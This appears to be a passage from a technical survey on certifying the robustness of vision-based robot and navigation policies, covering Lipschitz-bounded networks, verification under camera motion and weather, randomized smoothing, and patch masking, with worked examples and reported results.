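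Each competition problem is a single query, but a binary search for a threshold might take ten. At 100 seconds per query, the search would take up to 17 minutes per observation, or nearly six days for a route of 500 steps. A tester with a camera policy will therefore usually have to test only a sample of observations, preferably including junctions and other places where the margin is small.

Training can make a network easier to verify, but it may then perform worse on clean images. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained with a method that uses interval bounds. The share of images that a network classifies correctly, with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the result, is its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, two networks with the same design achieved:

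| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Across six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN still failed to reach a result for 2,994 of 60,000 images within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

*Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving* (Lami and Merola, 2025) presents a statistical framework for driving networks that steer directly from camera images. The framework tests image changes too small for people to notice and gives probabilistic guarantees about the network's behaviour. Like the sampled boxes described earlier, these guarantees do not provide a certified radius.

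### Networks with limited sensitivity

A designer can build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly as its inputs change, instead of computing bounds after training. A network is *1-Lipschitz* if its outputs never move farther than its inputs, measured here in Euclidean distance. It is *K-Lipschitz* if its outputs never move more than K times as far as its inputs.

This turns the margin into a certified radius. When the outputs move by some distance, the difference between two of them can change by at most √2 times that distance, which happens when one score rises and the other falls by the same amount. The decision therefore cannot change until the perturbation reaches a size of

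margin/(√2 × K).

The robot with 1.0 m of clearance on the left and 0.6 m on the right scored each side at twice its clearance, so K = 2. Its margin was 0.8, which gives 0.8/(2√2) ≈ 0.28 m, exactly the Euclidean threshold found earlier.

For an ordinary network, multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper bound on K, but this bound is often far too large to be useful. If ten layers can each stretch some input by a factor of 3, the bound is 59,049, even if no single perturbation is stretched that much in every layer.

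Networks with limited sensitivity avoid this by using layers that never stretch distances. A rotation, for example, can turn the vector (3, 4) into (−4, 3), leaving its length at 5. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal layers, which preserve length in the same way, and keeps them orthogonal throughout training. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network shifts values to neighbouring positions, which also preserves their length. Its activation function, a variant of the absolute value, is 1-Lipschitz, so it never stretches distances either.

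The largest versions of LipNeXt have 1 to 2 billion parameters, so these guarantees are no longer limited to small networks. Certifying an image takes one run of the network and a division, with no search or splitting. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier 1-Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean radius of 1.

That radius is small for a camera. If an image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly across them moves each value by only about two-thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by 8 steps has a length of about 12. A radius of 1 would cover very faint noise but not glare or a smear across the lens.

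LipNeXt also can't certify an existing vision-language navigator, because its guarantee comes from special layers that limit sensitivity to the input. A standard transformer's attention layers have no such limit. They multiply values computed from the input by one another, so their sensitivity grows with the size of those values. Replacing these layers would mean training a new model, which might navigate less well.

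Using LipNeXt only to process the camera images would not be enough either. It would limit how far a perturbation could move the image features, but the language model that receives them could still amplify the change. A guarantee would need a limit on every stage between the camera and the waypoint, including the memory that stores frames.

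## Thresholds for camera movement, lighting and weather

A limit on pixel changes that is large enough to cover a slightly turned camera would allow almost any image. A verifier can instead check a range of camera angles, or of another quantity such as fog strength.

### One angle moves every pixel

In the 640-pixel camera described earlier, with its 90-degree view, a point at an angle a from the centre of the view appears 320 × tan(a) pixels from the middle of the image. If the camera turns by an angle t, the point moves to

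320 × tan(a + t).

A turn of 1 degree shifts the image by anywhere from 5.6 pixels in the middle to about 11 at the edges. Nearly every pixel may change, but the single number t determines all the changes. The possible images therefore lie along a curve, while a pixel limit describes a box with one dimension per pixel value.

Suppose a strip of light one pixel wide slides from one pixel to the next against a dark background as the camera turns. After a shift of t pixels, the first pixel has a brightness of 1 − t and the second a brightness of t. If a policy's margin is the sum of the two minus 0.5, the margin is always 0.5 and the decision never changes. A verifier that bounds each pixel separately between 0 and 1 gets a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, which is inconclusive. Keeping both pixels as formulas in t gives the exact margin, (1 − t) + t − 0.5 = 0.5.

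There are two ways to give a verifier these formulas. One is to write the camera's geometry as extra network layers in front of the policy, as *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes. The other is to compute linear bounds on every pixel, then pass them through the policy. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) reports that the first way often gives loose bounds, and uses the second.

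### Errors from interpolation and splitting

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, compute such bounds for a camera that turns or shifts. For each pixel of the new image, the method works as follows:

1. Find the point in the original image that the pixel now shows.
2. Estimate the brightness there by averaging the four nearest pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. This is bilinear interpolation.
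3. Repeat this for a sample of angles, and fit straight lines below and above the results.
4. Move the lines apart until they enclose the brightness at every angle, including those between the samples.

The last step needs a bound on how fast the brightness can change. Suppose the error of a line changes by at most 0.5 per degree and is zero at two angles 0.2 degrees apart. Between those angles, the error can reach at most 0.5 × 0.2/2 = 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Halving the distance between samples halves this maximum, so the method keeps dividing the range until the uncertainty is small enough. Durand and colleagues used a limit of 0.01 in their main tests.

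Even well-placed lines can be too loose, because a pixel's brightness can rise and then fall as the scene slides past. Suppose the strip of light crosses three pixels instead of two, and the margin is the sum of their brightnesses minus 0.5. The true margin is then 0.5 throughout. The middle pixel is dark at the start and end and fully bright halfway, so any straight line that stays below its brightness is at or below zero halfway. The other two pixels are dark at that moment, so their lower lines are also at or below zero, and the lower bound on the margin is −0.5 at best. Splitting the range at the halfway point solves this, because each pixel's brightness then follows a straight line within each half.

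A real image needs more splits. When the 640-pixel camera turns by 2 degrees, the scene moves by 11 pixels in the middle and 23 at the edge, so a pixel's brightness may switch between rising and falling many times. In an image 84 pixels wide with the same view, the middle moves by only 1.5 pixels. Splitting also takes a lot of computation when several quantities vary at once. A camera's pose has six coordinates, three for position and three for rotation, and cutting each into ten pieces makes a million parts.

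Further splitting cannot remove the error caused by interpolation itself. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 0, 0.5 and 1 because a sharp edge runs through the middle one. If the camera turns by half a pixel, the edge falls exactly between two pixels, and a real camera would record 0 and 1. Interpolation gives 0.25 and 0.75. The proof covers this blurrier, interpolated image, so a tester should also photograph a few scenes at known angles and compare the policy's outputs on the real and interpolated images.

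Interpolation also can't supply the strip of room that comes into view at one side as the camera turns. Durand and colleagues normally fill this strip with black. For a network that classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), they proved the result over a 2.5-degree turn for 34% of images with black filling and for 42% with a mirrored part of the image instead.

The geometry is exact for any scene if the camera turns about its optical centre. If the camera shifts, near objects move more in the image than far ones, so the method applies only to flat surfaces such as a road sign or the floor.

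### What verifiers have proved about camera movement

Durand and colleagues tested existing classifiers on 100 images from each of three sets. For handwritten digits, the share of images with a proof fell quickly as they widened the range of sideways turns:

| Largest turn | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a proof | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

The share was 61% for digits and 69% for small photographs for rotations of up to 5 degrees in the plane of the image, but only 5% and 10% for tilting up or down by the same amount. Durand and colleagues suggest that the share is higher for in-plane rotation partly because training sets often include rotated copies of images. They proved nothing for traffic signs under any of the six movements, and 178 queries on that set timed out.

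They also tested a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They proved that its answer would not change for 16% of images under camera shifts of up to 10 cm, and for 1% under rotations of up to 1 degree. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness.

The network's decision on an image may be stable even without a proof. The solver gives a definite answer about the pixel bounds, but its counterexample may be an image within those bounds that no camera angle would produce. A tester can check whether the decision changes at real camera angles by running the network at a few hundred angles across the range, which takes little compute when only one quantity varies.

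A 3D model of the scene removes the restriction to flat surfaces. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, model scenes as up to 750,000 coloured, partly transparent blobs. For a continuous range of camera positions and rotations, they compute the lowest and highest possible value of every pixel. The difficulty is deciding which blobs are in front. If several could be, a simple calculation may count all their colours at full strength and turn the upper bound white. The method avoids this by working out, for each pair of blobs, whether one can hide the other. The resulting guarantee covers the modelled room, which may differ from the real one.

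In the verification competition described earlier, one set of problems also uses a 3D model made of densely measured points to test how networks recognise indoor objects as the camera moves. Kaulen and colleagues give 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the tiny ranges of movement. With the 640-pixel camera, a turn of 0.00025 degrees would shift the middle of the picture by about a thousandth of a pixel.

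Earlier work covered much larger movements by accepting a statistical guarantee. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022) certified image classifiers against camera movement, which its authors believed was a first. The method builds a smoothed classifier by combining the original classifier's answers for views from many randomly moved cameras. It reached a certified accuracy of 81.7% for shifts of up to 10 cm towards or away from the scene. Rendering so many views is slow, so *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) adds the randomness to the 2D pixels instead. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a workshop paper, criticizes statistical methods because they can issue false certificates, and presents a deterministic alternative.

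### Scenes with several moving parts

Estornell and colleagues studied images in which each object moves differently. Their hardest example is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second both rotates and travels with the end of the first. The method bounds the pixels of each arm separately and then blends them into one image. It also needs a mask for each arm, a number between 0 and 1 that records how much of a pixel the arm covers:

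pixel = mask × arm + (1 − mask) × background.

If the arm and background are both grey with value 0.5, the blended pixel is 0.5 for any mask value. With a mask between 0.2 and 0.6, interval arithmetic would give 0.1 to 0.3 for the first term and 0.2 to 0.4 for the second, so the pixel's range would be 0.3 to 0.7. The method keeps linear formulas through the blending to reduce this loss of precision.

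The controllers were six-layer fully connected networks trained on colour images, for Acrobot and two simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Starting from a range of possible positions, the method bounds the image, then the controller's action and then the next position. Bounding the images for one step took the following times on a desktop computer with a graphics processor:

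| Image size | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 s | 4.8 s | 4.9 s |
| 50 × 50 | 1.1 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| 100 × 100 | 4.3 s | 17 s | 26 s |

The study reports how closely the bounds fit simulated runs, but it sets no tolerance for the action and does not report what share of cases were proven. The fit worsened with each further step and tended to be worse for larger images. Each image size had its own controller, so image size may not explain that difference.

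These results are not robustness thresholds, because the arms really move and a good controller should respond. The same calculation would give a threshold if the transformation described a camera error. Someone would also have to separate the scene into objects, which is easy for two arms on a plain background but much harder in a furnished room.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Weather has no simple formula like the one for a turning camera. Ghalan and colleagues therefore used a driving simulator to record pairs of images from identical camera positions, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The verifier then covers every blend of the two:

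image(s) = clear + s × (disturbed − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

Because s is the only unknown, its range is easy to split, and it was cut into 16 pieces at each camera position. An earlier split into four pieces gave a bound of 1.07 times the tolerance in one case.

The tolerance is based on the width of the lane. The car drives at 8.9 m/s and has 67 cm to spare on each side. A steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up that space in 1.85 seconds, the assumed duration of an error. The proof requires the average error over all positions on the route to stay within 0.84 degrees for every combination of strengths.

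There were two roads and two networks for each, one trained only in clear conditions and one in all four. Each network also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. Of the 12 cases with a disturbance, the verifier proved five, at a cost of a few minutes each on one graphics processor:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
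| Highway, all conditions | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
| Urban road, clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Urban road, all conditions | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

The car stayed in its lane in all five proven cases. The match on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85-second figure by checking when cars on that highway began to leave their lane. They used the same figure on the urban road without adjusting it.

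In the two urban cases where the agent drove well without a proof, the verifier found actual combinations of strengths, different at each position, that pushed the average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so loose bounds were not the reason the proofs failed. Real fog is unlikely to thicken and thin in exactly the most harmful pattern, so requiring the error to stay within tolerance for every combination is probably too strict.

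In another respect the requirement is too lenient, because a proof about the average error doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. The 133 positions on the urban road are 1.6 seconds apart. An error of twice the tolerance at two neighbouring positions could last long enough to take the car out of its lane, but would raise the average by only 3% of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

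On the urban road, the clear-trained network's average error exceeded the tolerance at some strengths between the recorded conditions. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength but 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. In fog, it was 0.69 times at full strength and 1.01 times at 0.41. Testing only the recorded images would have missed both of these larger errors. Ghalan and colleagues say that this explains why the car left its lane on every lap. But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance, so the intermediate strengths cannot be the whole explanation. The average may also have hidden a large error on one bend.

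A blend also differs from real intermediate weather. Suppose full fog lets through half the light from an object 10 m away. Light from 40 m away is then halved four times, leaving a sixteenth. Fog of half the density would let through a quarter from 40 m, but a half-strength blend retains 53%, so distant objects stand out about twice as clearly as they should. Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical formula for fog, but their network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

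The same bounds could give a certified radius for each decision. If a network's steering stays within the tolerance on the first seven of the 16 pieces at some position, its certified radius there is 7/16, or about 0.44 of the way to full fog. A tester would have to state which recorded fog counts as full fog, with a value of 1.

### Camera position and a robot arm

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) verifies only the part of the policy after the image encoder, because large encoders are too deep for useful bounds. The policy controls a simulated robot arm that puts a bowl in a drawer. A fixed encoder condenses the camera images into 32 numbers, and a smaller network computes the next ten actions from these numbers, the arm's state and the task. The study covers camera shifts of up to 1 mm along each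 axis and rotations of up to 1 degree about each.

Huang and colleagues allow each of the 32 numbers to change by up to 0.24 and compute a range that provably contains the resulting actions for every combination of such changes. The proof does not cover every camera pose, because they do not prove that a pose within the limits changes each number by at most 0.24. In tests with random poses, the changes stayed within 0.24 for between 76% and 100% of the starting situations, depending on the run.

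Huang and colleagues calculated their headline figure, the 99% radius, with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They took 200 starting situations, drew one random camera pose for each and recorded the largest change in any movement command over 16 saved moments. The 99% radius is the 199th smallest of the 200 results. If a new situation comes from the same distribution, its result is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 99% radius is at most 2/201, or about 1%.

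That 1% is an average over situations and poses, so a camera bracket that has slipped to one bad angle could still exceed the radius in every situation. Random poses would also rarely reach a corner of the range, since the chance that all six coordinates are within 10% of their limits is one in a million.

Training with the proven range as a penalty made the policy less sensitive. The median 99% radius over three training runs fell from 0.191 to 0.111, in the policy's own action units, while the arm still succeeded in at least 85% of attempts. Training against a gradient-based attack gave 0.138, and one of its three runs fell below the required success rate. Even with the penalty, the proven ranges remained loose, typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find, compared with more than 500 times without it.

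This radius bounds how much the action can change for a fixed camera error, which is the reverse of a robustness threshold. A tester with a limit on the change in action could repeat the calibration with smaller camera errors until the radius falls within that limit. The camera error found this way would still be an estimate with a stated confidence, so it could not serve as a certified radius.

### Changes described in words

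*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses text to describe changes that have neither a formula nor a pair of matching images, such as a different style of furniture. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and labels an image with the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Two descriptions, such as "a photo of a corridor" and "a photo of a dark corridor", define a plane in the space of embeddings. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane towards the second description and leaves the rest unchanged.

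For any two labels, the margin at a rotation angle φ then has the form

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the image and the labels. Solving for zero gives the exact angles at which the label can change. In one of their examples, a photo of gyoza keeps its label until the image is 77% of the way to "triangular gyoza", where the label switches to samosa.

The result is exact only for the rotated embedding. Applying it to real images requires assuming that similarity to a phrase measures how strongly an image has the property described, and that the embedding of a real image of the darkened corridor lies within some distance δ of the rotated one. Yang and colleagues prove that the label doesn't change wherever the margin exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings, but the user has to choose δ.

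The length of the safe interval depends heavily on δ. Suppose the margin between "door" and "wall" is 0.1 cos φ − 0.1 sin φ, the image starts at 0 degrees and the second description is at 60. The label changes at 45 degrees, 75% of the way to the second description. With δ = 0.1 and the two labels 0.5 apart, the margin has to exceed 0.05, so the safe interval ends at about 24 degrees, or 40% of the way.

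To check the first assumption, Yang and colleagues compared their intervals with sequences of real images. The share of the range over which the label stayed the same differed between the two by 0% to 7.3% for lighting on three image sets, and by 26.8% for viewpoint changes on aircraft. They had used the same model to help order the images, so the comparison is not fully independent. They caution against treating the certificates as guarantees for safety-critical use.

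An agent that looks for an object by comparing each view with the object's name could use these intervals to find weak spots. The intervals don't apply to a navigator whose language model produces waypoints, because the formula relies on choosing the most similar label.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Study | What changes | Range | Policy or model | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durand and colleagues | Camera rotation or shift | Main tests up to 5° or 1 m | Image classifiers | Proof for every interpolated image in the range |
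| *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* | Camera shift in depth | ±10 cm | Smoothed image classifier | Statistical |
| Estornell and colleagues | Positions of moving parts | Chosen range of starting positions | Controllers for three simulated tasks | Proof for every position in the range |
| Ghalan and colleagues | Fog, night or low sun | Every blend from clear to full strength | Small steering networks | Proof about the average steering error |
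| Huang and colleagues | Camera pose | ±1° and ±1 mm on each axis | Robot-arm policy | Proof for the 32-number box, statistical for camera poses |
| Yang and colleagues | A property described in words | From one description to another | CLIP classifier | Exact for embeddings, with assumptions about real images |

None of these studies gives a proven threshold, in degrees of camera tilt, for a navigation policy's decision, but the components needed to compute one for a small policy exist. A tester could compute Durand and colleagues' pixel bounds for a turning camera, pass them through one of the steering networks and check each decision against a steering tolerance. A binary search over the angle would then give a certified radius in degrees, valid for interpolated images.

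## Certifying large policies by adding noise or masking the image

The proofs described so far mostly follow a range of values through every layer of a network. In a navigator with billions of parameters, that range soon becomes too wide to prove anything. A tester can instead run the network many times on altered copies of one observation and combine the answers. Adding random noise to the copies makes the combined answer insensitive to small changes anywhere in the image, while masking parts of them can protect the answer against a patch, whatever the patch looks like.

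### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* turns a policy into a *smoothed policy*, which makes many copies of the observation, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the original policy on all of them and takes the most common action.

A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the shifted cloud still overlaps with the original one, so the vote cannot change much, however erratic the network is. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, give the standard certificate, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. Suppose the noise on each input follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original policy picks the leading action on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

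σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The robot with 1.0 m of clearance on the left and 0.6 m on the right had a Euclidean threshold of 0.28 m. If both readings get noise with σ = 0.2 m, the tie between left and right is 0.28/0.2 = 1.41 standard deviations away, so the robot turns left on 92% of the noisy copies. The formula gives 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.28 m, which matches the exact threshold. A flat boundary like this one is the worst case for a given p, because a shift straight towards it reduces the votes for the original decision as fast as possible. With any other boundary, the smoothed policy's threshold is at least as large as the formula's result.

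### CROP's certificate for a single action

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied smoothing to policies trained by Q-learning, in which a network estimates each action's value. CROP averages each action's value over the noisy copies and takes the action with the highest average. (It also bounds the total reward of a run, which the next section covers.)

The method rescales the averages so that the network's lowest possible value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the best action then has an average of q₁ and the runner-up q₂, the certified radius is

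r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

With σ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.3, this gives

r = 0.25 × (0.842 + 0.524) ≈ 0.34.

The proof gives each action a score of σ × Φ⁻¹(q). When the observation moves by some Euclidean distance, each score changes by at most that distance. In the example, the scores are 0.42 and −0.26, which are 0.68 apart. At worst, a perturbation lowers the higher score and raises the lower one by its full length, so it must have a length of at least 0.34 to make them equal.

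A radius of 0.34 is tiny for a camera image, as was LipNeXt's radius of 1. A perturbation of length 0.34, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by only about 0.2 of one grey level out of 255. The noise has a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels. The policy therefore has to work on barely recognisable images to be certified against a change that nobody could see. The radius is also too small to cover turning one pixel from black to white, which has a length of √3 ≈ 1.7.

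The same formulas are much more useful when there are few inputs. Suppose a lidar policy has nine inputs, each with a fixed error limit, and each error is measured as a multiple of its limit. If all nine errors are at their limits, the perturbation's length is √9 = 3. Suppose also that the policy keeps its action on 99% of noisy copies when the noise's standard deviation is 1.3 times each limit. The voting certificate is then 1.3 × 2.33 ≈ 3.0, which covers every combination of errors within the limits. For a limit of 25 mm, the noise's standard deviation would be about 33 mm.

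### Sampling error and the range of values

CROP can only estimate the averages, for which Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies. To allow for sampling error, the method lowers the best action's average and raises the runner-up's by

√(ln(1/α)/(2m)),

where m is the number of copies and α is the accepted chance that each bound is wrong. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.05, the correction is 0.012, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.34 to 0.32. With 100 copies it is 0.12, and the radius drops to 0.16. If the two averages differ by less than twice the correction, CROP issues no certificate, but the agent still takes the action with the higher average.

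Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. That is low for a safety claim, but raising the confidence by setting α to 0.001 increases the correction only to 0.019.

Only the estimate of the averages depends on chance. If the two bounds hold, the radius covers every perturbation up to that length. This guarantee is stronger than the 99% radius for the robot arm described earlier, which covered randomly drawn camera poses.

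The formula also needs the network's lowest and highest possible values, which are usually unknown. Wu and colleagues estimate them from sample runs and clip any output outside the estimated range. The certificate stays valid even if the estimate is wrong, because the agent also acts on the clipped values. But if the range is twice as wide as necessary, 0.8 and 0.3 might become 0.65 and 0.40, which cuts the radius to 0.16. If the range is too narrow, clipping can make a good action and a better one look equal.

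### A guarantee for the smoothed policy only

The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, not to the original network. Suppose a lidar policy turns left unless the front reading is between 0.600 and 0.601 m, in which case it turns right. At a reading of 0.602 m, an error of 1 mm changes its decision. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 50 mm, at most 0.8% of the noisy readings fall in that band, so the smoothed policy turns left with a certified radius of 0.12 m. Quoting that radius for the original policy would overstate its threshold more than a hundredfold.

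To benefit from the certificate, the robot has to run the smoothed policy at every step. Wu and colleagues needed 2 to 9 seconds to process 10,000 copies on a graphics processor, using networks far smaller than a vision-language navigator. Qwen's navigator makes five predictions a second, so processing that many copies one at a time would take over half an hour per decision.

Using fewer copies saves time but makes the robot's own vote more subject to chance. Suppose an error of 0.25 m pushes the two-sensor robot straight towards the tie. Left then wins on only 57% of noisy copies, and a vote over 100 copies goes to the right about 8% of the time, even though the error is within the certified radius of 0.28 m.

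Smoothing can also make a policy perform worse. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studied teams of four simulated robots crossing a small grid. Each robot receives 75 values describing the walls, the other robots and the direction of its goal in the surrounding 5 by 5 cells. With a standard policy, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 reduced success to about 65% for all five training methods tested. Ahmed therefore runs the policies without smoothing and uses the certified radius only to compare training methods.

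The radius can mislead even when it is used only to compare policies. The policy with the largest average radius, 0.207, got only 57.5% of robots to their goals without smoothing, while the recommended policy had a radius of 0.141 and a success rate of 95%. The test also could not certify a radius above 0.22, which is what a unanimous vote gives with 500 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence.

These radii are small compared with the attacks in the same study. The strongest attack on the standard policy, which could change each value by up to 0.2, cut its success rate to 2.5%. A change of 0.2 in all 75 values has a length of 1.7, about 12 times the recommended policy's average radius.

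### Certified radii in games and simulated driving

Wu and colleagues tested up to nine training methods in four environments. In Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, three policies trained to resist perturbations kept their scores even with noise of σ = 4.0. One of them, RadialRL, reached a certified radius of 1.6 at σ = 1.0, but its radius shrank with more noise. The radii for two versions of another method, SA-MDP, kept growing with more noise and passed 2.0 at σ = 4.0. Ordinary training, training with random noise and training on attacked images all produced small radii at every noise level. A change of length 1.6, spread evenly over the game's full colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, alters each value by about 1.3 grey levels.

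RadialRL's peak reflects a trade-off in the formula. More noise increases σ but also brings the averages of the best action and the runner-up closer together, so the best setting depends on the policy and the task. In Pong, nearly all methods did best with σ between 0.01 and 0.03, about a hundredth of what the most robust Freeway policies tolerated.

The radius in Pong also changed with the ball's position. It grew as the ball flew back towards the agent's paddle and fell sharply when the opponent missed and the ball left the screen. An average over the whole game would hide those low points.

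CARRL, the method described earlier that picks the action with the best worst-case value, did well in the other two environments, which have few inputs. It had an advantage at higher noise levels when balancing a pole on a cart, and at low noise levels in a motorway simulation where the agent changes lanes and speed.

### Waypoints and other continuous outputs

Averaging is risky if a policy outputs a position or a direction. A navigator that faces a pillar might place its waypoint to the left on half of the noisy copies and to the right on the other half, so the average would be inside the pillar. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem with a simulated quadrotor that can fly through either of two gaps. In one batch of 100 flights, the original policy crashed 36 times, a version with averaged outputs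 crashed 41 times, and the paper's own method crashed 10 times.

The method sorts the outputs from the noisy copies into clusters, drops outliers and averages within each cluster. It then picks one cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely to be picked. For every perturbation up to a chosen length, it gives a minimum probability that the output lies in one of several boxes, each drawn around one cluster.

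This does not certify an unchanged decision, because a perturbation could send the quadrotor through the other gap while the output stays inside the boxes. Certifying only one box doesn't help much either, because if the two gaps are equally likely, the output lands in each box only about half the time, even without a perturbation. The guarantee also covers each step separately, not the whole flight.

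### Turning generated text into a discrete action

Vision-language models pose a different problem for voting because they generate text. A simple count would treat "Turn left" and "I will turn left" as different actions. Seferis and colleagues add an oracle, a program or second model that sorts each output into one of a fixed set of classes. For a service robot, the classes could be commands such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open", and the oracle might only have to correct typos. For free-form answers, a language model can judge which ones mean the same thing. The fixed-command version would suit a navigator that can only go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

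The oracle may make mistakes. With two classes and an error rate of ε in both directions, Seferis and colleagues calculate the true share p of an answer from the share q that the oracle reports:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If the oracle reports 90% and errs 5% of the time, the true share is 94.4%, so using the reported 90% is cautious. This assumes both kinds of error are equally common. If the oracle misreads 30% of "right" answers as "left" and never the reverse, a reported 60% for left means only 43% of the answers were really left. This matters less on a robot, which carries out whatever command the oracle passes on. The oracle is then part of the policy, so the vote already includes its mistakes.

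Seferis and colleagues tested only the classification of replies as harmful or harmless, not robot commands. They gave the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6 harmful requests, each with an image, and added noise (σ = 0.5) to the images. Another model, Gemma 2, judged the replies. For one of the four requests they plot individually, the certificate failed because most replies were harmful.

Smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 copies. In these tests, 100 copies gave about half the average certified radius of 10,000, and the share of requests certified at a given radius fell by about 15% on average. Their approximation for the share of the ideal radius that n copies retain is

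1 − 1.64z/√n,

where z is about 3.3 at the confidence level they used. This gives 46% for 100 copies and 83% for 1,000.

The table lists their running times on four A100 graphics processors alongside the largest radius each number of copies could certify. The radii assume σ = 0.5, 99.9% confidence and a unanimous vote.

| Noisy copies | Time | Largest possible radius | Change per value in a 224 × 224 colour image |
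|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 s | 0.57 | 0.4 grey levels |
| 100 | 2.8 s | 0.75 | 0.5 grey levels |
| 1,000 | 38 s | 1.23 | 0.8 grey levels |

A slow robot could perhaps wait 2.8 seconds for a decision, but the guarantee would cover a change of only half a grey level. To cover 8 grey levels in every value with 100 copies, σ would have to be about 8, or eight times the full range from black to white, and no policy could navigate by images that noisy. The guarantee is even weaker for a navigator with memory. If it receives eight earlier frames as well as the current one, a perturbation could change all nine images, so the same radius allows only a third as much change per value.

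The camera-motion smoothing described earlier avoids this problem by adding noise to the camera's position instead of the pixels, which gives a radius in centimetres. But it covers only camera movement. Seferis and colleagues keep the written request fixed, because bell-curve noise has no direct counterpart for text.

### Masks that cover any patch

A sticker changes a few pixels by more than a Euclidean radius near 1 can cover. Masking works better here because it limits the size of the patch, not how much each pixel changes. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method for image classifiers, uses a set of masks placed so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to vision-language-action models.

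If square masks have sides of M pixels and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, they cover every patch with sides of up to

P = M − s + 1.

In a row of ten pixels, for example, masks over pixels 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10 are M = 4 pixels wide and start s = 3 pixels apart. Any patch two pixels wide fits under one of them, but a patch over pixels 3–5 does not.

The robot doesn't know which mask hides the patch, so CertVLA checks pairs of masks. For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, the procedure would be:

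1. Apply one mask to the image and record the policy's action.
2. Keep that mask in place and add each mask of the set in turn as a second one.
3. If the action stays the same every time, carry it out.
4. If it changes, start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must hide the patch completely. The image is then identical to a clean image with the same two masks, so the attacker cannot influence the resulting action. An action passes the check only if it matches that one.

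This lets a tester certify a saved clean observation without running any attacks. Suppose the policy chooses "forward" for every pair of masks on the clean image. If someone adds a patch, any action that passes the check must still be "forward". A first mask that hides the patch will pass, so the masked policy keeps its decision for every patch with sides of up to P pixels. P is then a certified radius. As with noise, the guarantee does not cover the original policy.

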